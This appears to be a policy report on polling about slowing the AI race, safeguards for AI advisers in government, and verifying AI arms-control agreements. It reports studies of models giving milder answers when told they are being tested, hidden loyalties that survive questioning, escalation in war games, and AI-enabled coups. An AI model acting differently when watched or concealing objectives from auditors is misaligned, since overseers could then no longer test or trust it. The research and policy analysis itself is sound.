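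To identify a trap, a pollster would need to ask each person whether their country should race if its rival does, and whether they would prefer both countries to hold back rather than both race. Only people who answer yes to both questions are in the trap.

### Faster or slower

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from this year.

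| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Too fast, slow down or stop | Too slow or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% | 7% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 6% |
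| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% | 1% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should AI companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% | 5% |

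Hardly anyone wants AI to go faster, but how many people want it slowed or stopped depends on the question. In polls taken within two weeks of each other, 12 per cent chose "stop" in CBS's and 30 per cent in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's option probably sounded more reasonable because the stop would end once someone had checked the systems. In another September poll, by the progressive firm Data for Progress, 68 per cent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 63 per cent of Republicans were in favour. Some supporters may have wanted only one of the bill's two measures.

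The September and October polls followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and calls from industry leaders to slow down, but the majority existed before these events. In February, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up, in a poll commissioned by a think tank that favours caution.

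People may want a slower pace for reasons that have little to do with rivalry between states. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes one respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, who was mainly worried about self-driving trucks taking his job. A government could ease that worry with labour laws and still race to build military AI. Many people also do not reject the technology altogether. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), almost half disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

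Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain) for Politico on 13–15 September. Respondents chose between pausing AI to reduce risks, because it was already advanced enough, and continuing in order to gain significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 31 to 40 per cent, according to ITnews.

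People outside the United States may see AI differently. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries that Gallup surveyed. Someone who likes AI could still want it to develop carefully, but the result is a reason not to treat American opinion as the world's. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, also cautions against this.

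### When the question mentions China

The CBS poll comes closest to showing the trap pattern in a single sample. A majority wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, yet according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These majorities may not be the same people. If 55 per cent hold one view and 51 per cent the other, the overlap could be anywhere from 6 to 51 per cent. Unless CBS publishes how many respondents gave both answers, no one can tell how many Americans feel trapped and how many are on opposite sides.

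Other polls asked how much leadership matters. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that Americans care strongly about keeping their country's edge over China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half gave high importance to competing with China, while eight in ten gave it to human control. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar order of priorities in a poll commissioned by a campaign of artists and writers who want limits on AI. None of these questions attached a trade-off to leadership, so a respondent could ask for both leadership and safety.

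When pollsters do make people choose between caution and speed, most usually choose caution. A Fox News poll offered voters a careful approach that would manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that about eight in ten chose the careful approach. The share was almost the same in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), where 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, in answer to a question that did not mention a rival. However, Fox did not tell voters that the country might lose its lead by being careful. Change Research did state that risk in its April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, and most American voters still preferred stricter rules.

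An older survey by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, gives the clearest measure of how a rival changes opinion. It asked the same people the same question twice. At first, 19 per cent wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After the survey raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, that rose to 33 per cent, though half still wanted limits. Some people may have changed their answer because they felt they were expected to, and others may have kept theirs to seem consistent.

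If these answers are sincere, much of the American public would accept restraint without waiting for China. A Utah science teacher in the AP-NORC poll was impatient with the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". People like her are not in a competitive trap, and if their government raced anyway, it would be ignoring them.

But "falling behind" understates the worst case. If North alone held back, it could end up at the mercy of a rival with a decisive military advantage. Respondents may have imagined Chinese companies selling better chatbots, or doubted that stricter rules would cost America its lead. They might answer very differently if the question described a military defeat.

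Countries may also differ in their views because some have more to lose by falling behind. In the Politico poll, 53 per cent of people in both Britain and Canada would let their country fall behind in AI to put safety first. Neither country is leading the race, so they would give up less than the United States. Among Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, nearly half said the country should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026). Yet Trump voters also preferred pausing AI to continuing it, by 44 to 40 per cent. Some of them may well want a pause that does not leave America behind, which the trap prevents.

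### Would people welcome an agreement?

None of these polls asked whether rival countries should slow down together under an agreement that each could verify. That is the most important missing question, because the answers would distinguish people who want to win the race from people who only fear losing it.

A 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, came fairly close to asking whether citizens want the race. Half thought the United States should use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, while 23 per cent preferred to race China. But the first option relied on American power to restrain everyone, and China would have no obvious reason to accept that.

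Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best evidence that includes China. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. Because the researchers varied these features independently, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

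Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation. The preference for international over national regulation was only about a quarter as large, though it was stronger for AI in warfare, where an arms race would be most dangerous. People in five countries favoured international regulation. In the two leading AI powers, whose agreement would matter most, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese participants preferred national regulation. Chinese participants also leaned slightly towards safety over innovation, but the difference could be due to chance.

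This is only indirect evidence about a slowdown. Someone who wants their own government to write the rules could still support a treaty that limits what all governments may do. Chinese participants may also have trusted their government more. In a 2023 international study by KPMG, cited in the same Axios article, 86 per cent of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent in the United States. However, some people in China may have said they were confident out of politeness or caution.

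Mistrust of the other side could be a bigger obstacle to mutual restraint than attachment to national rules. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. Even people who would much prefer mutual restraint may want to race if they expect the other side to cheat.

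A better survey could tell a random group of respondents that China had agreed to slow down and accept inspections, and tell the rest that it had refused. If support for an American slowdown were much higher in the first group, that would be good evidence of a trap. If support were about the same in both groups, most people's views would not depend on what China did.

### Letting AI decide

People might also welcome AI into government without anyone imposing it on them. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 US adults how AI would affect the effectiveness and efficiency of government over the next ten years. Twenty-four per cent expected a positive effect, 31 per cent a negative one and 28 per cent an equal mix. Among Republicans, 32 per cent expected a positive effect and 22 per cent a negative one, while among Democrats 17 per cent expected a positive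 effect and 37 per cent a negative one. This difference may partly reflect how they felt about the Republican administration that would be using it.

Support varies with the task. In April 2025, 53 per cent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) that AI should assist police in identifying suspects, but only 30 per cent wanted companies to use it to screen job applications and 27 per cent wanted banks to use it to screen loans. The wording may matter, because "screen" suggests more strongly than "assist" that the software makes the decision. Americans also seem fairly comfortable with AI in the armed forces. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), they gave six military uses an average rating of 4.9 on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding evacuation routes to identifying targets for air strikes, so the average could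 hide strong objections to some of them.

Better performance might not persuade people to hand decisions over to AI. Most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if the AI were proven more accurate (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports that three-quarters of Americans consider AI incapable of making ethical decisions. Decisions about war and peace are ethical as well as technical, so this suggests that few people would currently choose an AI ruler.

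But these questions compare AI with doctors or with an ideal of good judgement, not with actual politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither main party to do a good job of handling AI. Someone who trusts neither party might prefer an AI system to either party's candidate, even while doubting the system's ethics. So far, few people use AI to decide how to vote. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 10 per cent had used AI or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for in the 2026 midterm elections, and 21 per cent to learn about a candidate or an issue.

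If voters knowingly chose to give AI more power, that would not at first be capture, because the government would be doing what they wanted. It could become capture if they later changed their minds and could no longer take that power back.

### What people know and how they vote

Many people answer these questions without knowing much about AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under half of American adults correctly judged whether AI can deceive people, and fewer knew whether it can act to avoid being shut down. In the February survey by the Pew Research Center, 16 per cent of Americans were not sure whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. People without a settled view are especially likely to be swayed by how a question is worded.

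Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, argues that people's fear of AI has grown faster than their experience with it, and *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză* (Dima, 2026) quotes his prediction that experience will catch up. In five of the six countries in the Politico poll, at least a third of people rarely or never used AI. The surveys give some reason to doubt that knowledge will make people less cautious. Lundgren and Tallberg found more support for regulation among those who knew more about AI, and the Future of Life Institute found that those who scored highest on its quiz were the most likely to see the risks as a good reason not to develop advanced AI. However, knowledgeable people may differ in other ways, so learning about AI would not necessarily make everyone else more cautious.

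People who want slower AI also consider other issues when they vote. Shortly before the midterms, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. But a voter can hold that view and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. These voters also had no obvious party to reward, since 23 per cent of people in the AP-NORC poll trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more.

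People with more influence may also be less cautious than the average voter. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, participants with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs put safety first less strongly than other participants. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". That matches what nearly half of his voters said about staying ahead, though more of them wanted a pause than wanted development to continue.

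## Safeguards inside a government

A government can test its AI adviser, choose the adviser's instructions, decide who checks its advice and keep a record of its recommendations, all without a rival's consent. These safeguards work better against slanted advice than against a race that both sides have good reasons to run.

### Testing an adviser before use

Jensen and colleagues used their nuclear benchmark to work out how to test models on questions with no agreed right answer. They recommend asking each question several times and reporting how often the answers agree. In their tests, 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations were on questions that it gave a non-nuclear answer to on another attempt.

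Testers should also shuffle the options and count answers by meaning instead of by letter. On the arms control questions, Llama chose whichever option came second 65 per cent of the time, so a fixed order would have made it look more or less cooperative than it was. Jensen and colleagues also recommend varying the country that receives the advice and checking whether the options leave out an answer the model would prefer.

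Arms control needs its own test, because the restraint a model recommended in a crisis was a poor predictor of its advice on treaties. A ministry should also test the complete system that officials will use, since added instructions, documents and tools can change the advice. It should repeat the test after every update. Jensen and colleagues do not say how much inconsistency is acceptable, so each government would have to decide for itself.

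A test can mislead if the model reacts to being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to play a leader deciding whether to start a war, and to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered the average score from 21 to 7. Every model became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 27 to almost zero.

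The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the scores. Without it, that factor was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models, but adding it made civilian casualties the largest factor for 12 of the 20. This happened mainly because public support and the chance of success had less effect on the scores, and there was no clear sign that civilian casualties had more.

Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were being deceptive. They may have taken the sentence as a request for a humane answer. Either way, a ministry that told a model it was being tested would see milder advice than its officials would get in actual use. Chupilkin recommends testing with and without such cues, though a model might still detect subtler signs of a test.

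Testers need to check what a model recommends as well as whether it is honest. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes simulated disputes over Greenland. In one, Mistral Large 3 played the United States and reached the highest escalation score while telling few detectable lies. It justified coercion in legal and institutional language, so a test for deception alone could have missed the problem.

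Testing is more useful for rejecting bad advisers than for certifying good ones, because good results can't prove that an adviser is safe. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, no current method can verify that an advanced model will avoid decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### Changing the instructions and settings

Small changes to how officials use a model can make it less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' eight-country simulation using Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. The researchers changed the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks the most likely next word.

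They also tried three short additions to the instructions. One summarised research on escalation. Another told the model to write down, before acting, how it would balance its goals against the risk of provoking others, and the third told it to list ways to de-escalate. The table shows the average escalation score over ten simulations of each version.

| Version | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
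| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research added | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Told to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

In the original version, the countries took roughly six nuclear actions in total over the ten simulations. They took none with the de-escalation instruction. The conflicts still grew, but more slowly. On the last day, the average score was 6.5 with the instruction and 11.1 without it.

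A study of one small model in one game concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which is a lot to infer from so little evidence. The study shows that a model told to think about de-escalation will de-escalate more, but an official who wanted a hawkish answer could probably get one just as easily. A ministry could guard against this by fixing the instructions in advance and recording every change.

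The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so its results cannot be used to distinguish sensible restraint from giving in. A low temperature helps only if the model's most likely answer is mild.

### Rival scenarios instead of one forecast

After reviewing how American analysts had misjudged the Soviet war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed that analysts set out every major interpretation of the evidence on the most important questions. They would weight each interpretation by both the probability that it is correct and the risk to the country of wrongly rejecting it.

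The board suggested three interpretations for 1984. Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda to slow the American military build-up, or exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle or a weak economy. Or they might really have feared a first strike. The board granted that an analyst at the time could reasonably have considered real fear the least likely. But wrongly dismissing it would have been far more dangerous than wrongly dismissing either of the other two.

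The same method can change a decision about racing. Suppose North has the payoffs in the second table, where it gets 6 if both countries take care and 3 if both rush. North's AI adviser reports that South has probably decided to rush. If that were certain, North should rush too, because it would get 3 instead of the 1 it would get by taking care. But a fuller report, with probabilities invented for this example, might look like this:

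| Interpretation | Probability | North's result if it holds back | North's result if it rushes | Cost of wrongly rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South will race whatever North does | 50% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| South is undecided and will copy North | 40% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| South is not racing and could not start in time | 10% | 6 | 5 | 1 |

North gets 3.5 on average by holding back and 3.2 by rushing, so it should hold back, even though rushing looks better under the most likely interpretation alone. The single forecast left out the possibility that South's action would depend on North's choice.

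A biased adviser could still change the outcome by shifting the probabilities or exaggerating a downside. If it moved 10 percentage points from the undecided South to the determined one, holding back would be worth 3.0 and rushing would still be worth 3.2. With this method, officials can at least see which numbers the decision depends on, so they know what to question.

Weighing possible harms can also increase alarm. A Soviet leader who thought an American attack unlikely could have justified almost any precaution by pointing to the harm of being unprepared. To prevent this, the analysis has to include the risk that precautions will frighten the other side.

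The method the board described was untested. The board doubted that any simple reorganisation would bring the change about, and thought it would happen only if leaders insisted on such reports. A language model could draft a list of scenarios in seconds, but someone would have to check that the list included mutual restraint.

### Making human approval more than a formality

Human approval achieves little if the person approving lacks the time, knowledge or authority to refuse. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) presents recommendations from an Australian National University project on how AI might affect decisions to go to war. One contributor, the sociologist Jenny Davis, argues for "experts-in-the-loop". She wants senior officers and intelligence specialists to make these decisions, with enough technical training to understand what the AI system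 can and cannot do. Technical knowledge alone is not enough, because a technician might understand the software but not the rival state.

Other contributors recommend writing down in advance what the system does and what people do, and stating that political and military leaders remain responsible. Sienknecht proposes an oversight body of lawyers, ethicists, technical experts and members of civil society to advise these leaders.

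Erskine and Davis warn that an institution can build deference to AI into its procedures by cutting the time for checks until people regard the checks as redundant. Neil Renic suggests exercises that vary how long people have to make a decision, to find the point at which they can no longer think it through or override the system. A government could then require more time than that for any decision that can wait.

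American hiring rules provide one definition of real review. Federal agencies must apply extra safeguards when an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* reports that an output is generally not considered a principal basis if an authorised official independently reviews the data behind it, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. An official screening applicants must look at the underlying record rather than rely only on the AI summary. By that standard, a minister who ordered a mobilisation after reading only an AI summary would have left the decision to the system.

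But the personnel office issued this guidance to encourage agencies to use more AI, and an agency that records a review can avoid the extra safeguards. The record may not show whether the review was careful or hasty. One way to check would be to slip wrong recommendations into training exercises and count how many the officials catch.

People also need to feel free to object. The official inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war criticised flawed intelligence and groupthink, and in 2018 the Ministry of Defence responded with a handbook that encourages everyone to question plans and advises them on how to make a "reasonable challenge". Like most of the Australian recommendations, the handbook rests on experience and expert judgement, and no experiment has shown that it would stop a cabinet from following bad AI advice.

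### Several suppliers, or a public model

A government could consult models from different companies. Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of their eight models. The two models' patterns of answers differed significantly in 27 pairs on escalation, 10 on arms control, and none on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons. A second model would therefore often give different advice in a crisis, but would do so less often on a treaty.

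Models that give different answers can still share a bias. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, all eight models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. Suppose a government consults three models, and each wrongly recommends rushing one time in five. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together less than 1 per cent of the time. If they learned the same error from the same text, they will be wrong together 20 per cent of the time, and their agreement will make the government more confident.

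A leader can also pick whichever adviser gives the desired answer. Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office supplied its own intelligence analysis. Douglas Feith, who oversaw it, said it was healthy to criticise the CIA's work, while Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support a policy the administration already preferred. The 1990 board did not want estimates to become a debating contest. Rather than choose one model's answer, officials could combine all the models' answers into one list of scenarios, including any that appeared in only one answer.

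Another option is a publicly owned model. The security expert Bruce Schneier expects that any AI system that advises a government "will be hacked", and that governments will adopt their own models for sensitive negotiations. Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?* reports that he sees Switzerland's Apertus, a model built by public institutions, as the forerunner of such models. A ministry could use one without sending its questions to a company or serving a company's profits.

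Public ownership would also protect a government from a supplier withdrawing its model. However, it would give whoever runs the government more control over the model's advice, and a ruling party could slant that advice as easily as a company could. Publishing the model's data and code would help outsiders notice a slant, but it would also let foreign governments study the model's weaknesses.

### Open records and audits for hidden loyalties

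*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, is about the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power. Several of its proposals would also help against capture. It recommends telling legislators from all major parties what the most powerful systems can do, who uses them and for what, and how their makers trained them to behave. Where secrecy prevents full publication, the public would get an edited version of this information.

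The most useful records of an AI system that advises on foreign policy would be the exact questions officials asked, its answers and the decisions that followed. A committee could use them to notice if the system had recommended against every arms control proposal for a year. But the records would not show why the system gave an answer, and the committee might see them only after officials had made the decision.

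Forethought also recommends giving legislatures and oversight bodies access to the same AI capabilities as the executive. Otherwise, a ministry could use AI to write a persuasive 500-page case for a new weapon overnight that a handful of legislative staff would have to answer. Equal access would narrow that gap, but both sides might then depend on the same model.

An *alignment audit* checks a model for a hidden objective, such as a secret loyalty to a company's head or a foreign state. Questioning the model may not be enough, because someone could have trained it to behave well under questioning. Forethought wants auditors to examine the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code and logs from its development. Outsiders should do the audit where possible. If a company refuses them full access, its own staff could do a deeper audit alongside a more limited external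 one.

Methods for detecting secret loyalties in AI models are immature, and Forethought calls for more research on them. An audit for secret loyalties could also miss a bias that nobody intended, such as a tendency to exaggerate threats that a model picked up from the books it was trained on. A government would therefore still need to test the model's advice.

A leader bent on taking power could remove many of these protections. Forethought answers that some are hard for one person to undo, such as contract terms that both sides must agree to change. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard a government may push against such terms. Forethought also argues that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so even removable protections could help.

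### What current rules require

American rules provide some of these safeguards. A clause from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, took effect on 19 October 2026. It lets the government test the language models it buys for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend their use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suppliers must make reasonable efforts to have their models acknowledge uncertainty. The clause also covers notice of changes to a model and moving data elsewhere when a contract ends, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

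The Pentagon issued its own contract guidance the same month, based on two principles from an executive order, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that suppliers have 15 business days to respond to a notice that a model's output may break the rules. That response time could work for a persistent slant but is too long for a crisis, since the Able Archer exercise lasted five days. In addition, the neutrality principle concerns ideology, so a model that consistently overestimated a rival's hostility might still comply with it.

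Other parts of the policy work against these safeguards. *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies should avoid making suppliers disclose model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A full loyalty audit would need access to them. The White House memorandum behind this policy encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems but does not require them to, according to *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's broad wording could deter smaller suppliers, which would leave it with fewer independent advisers.

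A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons but does not clearly define them. In June a Senate committee approved a draft law that would make the requirements more specific. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that people would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, which would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, and it might not stop a model from recommending a launch to the person who decides.

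The draft gives the Pentagon's testing office the job of checking that the systems work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Congress had not passed the wider defence bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

The decisions that matter most to an arms race have the fewest rules on the use of AI. Japan's defence ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. The policy calls for a "human-centred" approach in which AI assists human judgement and people stay involved, but it gives little guidance on how political leaders should use AI when deciding whether to go to war. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known general law on AI, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

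### Would a careful government be too slow?

The main objection to these safeguards is that they take time, and a government may fear a rival that skips them. Osonde Osoba, a contributor to the Australian project, describes a hypothetical case in which clumsy AI oversight slows a country's decisions so much that deterrence weakens. In a rivalry like the one in the first table, each government would drop its checks whatever the other did.

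This pressure already affects policy. In May a senator asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, whether the rules on autonomous weapons were keeping up with a proposed increase in one programme's budget from $225 million to $55 billion. Michael replied that they "absolutely" needed updating, partly because of what an adversary could do, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He gave the example of an interceptor in space that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch, which is too little time to convene a panel of experts.

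Much of the checking, however, happens before a crisis, so tests, audits, contract terms and well-chosen instructions don't slow a minister down during one. Most decisions that drive an arms race, such as whether to fund a weapon or accept a treaty, take months, so an extra week to compare scenarios would rarely give a rival a decisive lead.

Governments can also use fast systems for tasks that give people more time. Benjamin Zala, another contributor to the Australian project, suggests limiting the uses of AI warnings of an attack and giving priority to tasks such as planning evasive manoeuvres. A country that can move its forces out of danger has less need to fire first.

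Renic argues that some inefficiency is valuable. He compares military decisions to the supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic because companies had removed all their spare capacity. Slack in a decision process lets people improvise when events do not match the system's training. Speed also makes mistakes harder to repair. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, thinks adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

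These replies are weakest when a surprise attack could destroy a country's ability to respond. A few minutes might matter then, and a government could reasonably refuse to give them up while its rival kept them. The government also cannot easily see whether the rival checks its own systems, so even two governments that wanted to keep people in charge might each assume that the other had stopped doing so.

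## Safeguards between governments

A government that tests its advisers and keeps people in charge can still end up in a race, because its rival's choices can make rushing its best response. To escape, the rivals have to change what each gains by rushing, either through an agreement or by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Either way, each side has to be able to see what the other is doing, which is harder with AI than with missiles.

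### When an agreement changes the best reply

In the first table for North and South, each country gets 6 if both take care, but North gets 7 by rushing alone. A promise alone does not change those numbers, so North would do best to sign it and rush anyway. An agreement works only if a country that secretly rushes gets less than 6. That requires visible violations, a credible response, and little gain from early cheating.

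Suppose inspectors have probability *q* of catching a secret rush early enough for the rival to catch up, and the rival then rushes too with probability *r*. If both happen, North gets 5, as in any mutual rush. Cheating therefore gives North 7 − 2*qr* on average, so North keeps its word only if *qr* is above one half. If inspectors catch 70 per cent of violations in time and the rival responds 70 per cent of the time, *qr* is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, slightly too low to deter cheating.

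The required level of *qr* also depends on the value of a head start. If rushing alone were worth 9, *qr* would have to be above three quarters. Negotiators can make a head start less valuable by setting the limit well short of the dangerous point, so that a government that cheats is still far from that point when inspectors find out. This may be difficult with AI if systems that speed up AI research turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

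Inspections can be far less reliable in the second table and still work. North does not want to cheat there, and it holds back if it thinks the chance that South will do the same is above two thirds. Suppose North first puts that chance at 60 per cent, and inspectors always clear an honest country but miss half of all cheats. A clean report then raises North's estimate to 75 per cent, which is enough to stop the race.

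Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that fears for its survival. The United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, holding back would become the safer choice, even though the agreement could still fail.

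### What past arms control achieved

The Cold War provides the longest record of hostile powers checking on each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how both sides built larger weapons, put more warheads on each missile and improved their defences, until the build-up made both less secure. They then negotiated limits on what threatened stability most. One treaty restricted missile defences, another banned a class of missiles, and later ones cut the number of long-range weapons.

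The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed the Pershing IIs that had alarmed Moscow four years earlier, along with the Soviet SS-20s they were meant to counter. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, experts developed equipment that could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off, so neither side had to rely on the other's word.

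Such agreements last only while both sides want them. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002. It left the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent, and probably a closer one for AI. It bans an entire kind of weapon but has no formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* gives three reasons why decades of talks have failed to add inspections, and all three apply to AI: companies as well as governments do the research, the ability to do it has spread around the world, and most of it has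 both peaceful and military uses.

Some critics reject arms control in general because inspections can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and limits might weaken the balance of power that restrains an aggressor. Others think treaties are futile because they leave the conflict of interests in place. The historical record is not enough to fully refute these critics, because governments tend to sign treaties when relations are already improving, so a treaty may get credit for a peace that would have come anyway. But the claim that treaties are futile does not hold for rivals who arm mainly out of fear. In the second table, such rivals do better by holding back together, even though all their conflicting interests remain.

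### How inspectors might check AI

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, cited in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, pointed out three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and needs no missile silos, and it changes so fast that a negotiated limit may be out of date before anyone signs it. A stolen or copied model also fits on a few disks.

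Computing power is the most promising thing to count, because training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes monitoring chip shipments, keeping inventories and using features that report a chip's location. The main aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, but the same records could show whether a rival was assembling a secret data centre. Katzke and Futerman list other signs of a hidden project, such as its energy use, its suppliers and what its researchers are doing.

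Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick some chips, read their snapshots and rerun parts of the training to see whether the recorded run could have produced those snapshots. A developer who had secretly trained a larger model would have snapshots that did not match the record. The scheme works only if inspectors know where nearly all the chips are and nobody can tamper with the snapshots.

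*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests limiting such monitoring to military AI, to avoid burdening the rest of the economy. The paper also offers a hypothesis for others to test, that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in general ones. But a rule limited to military AI creates a loophole, since an army could train its model in a civilian data centre and claim it was a chatbot.

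Even perfect monitoring of AI training could confirm only that a rival had kept to a limit on the size of its models, not that its generals still made their own decisions. Inspectors can distinguish an SS-20 missile from an SS-25 by measuring neutrons, but they have no comparable way to distinguish a careful human approval from a hasty one. The paper also points out that an AI system might act against the orders of the government using it. Two governments could therefore sign an agreement in good faith, yet neither could guarantee that its own AI systems would comply.

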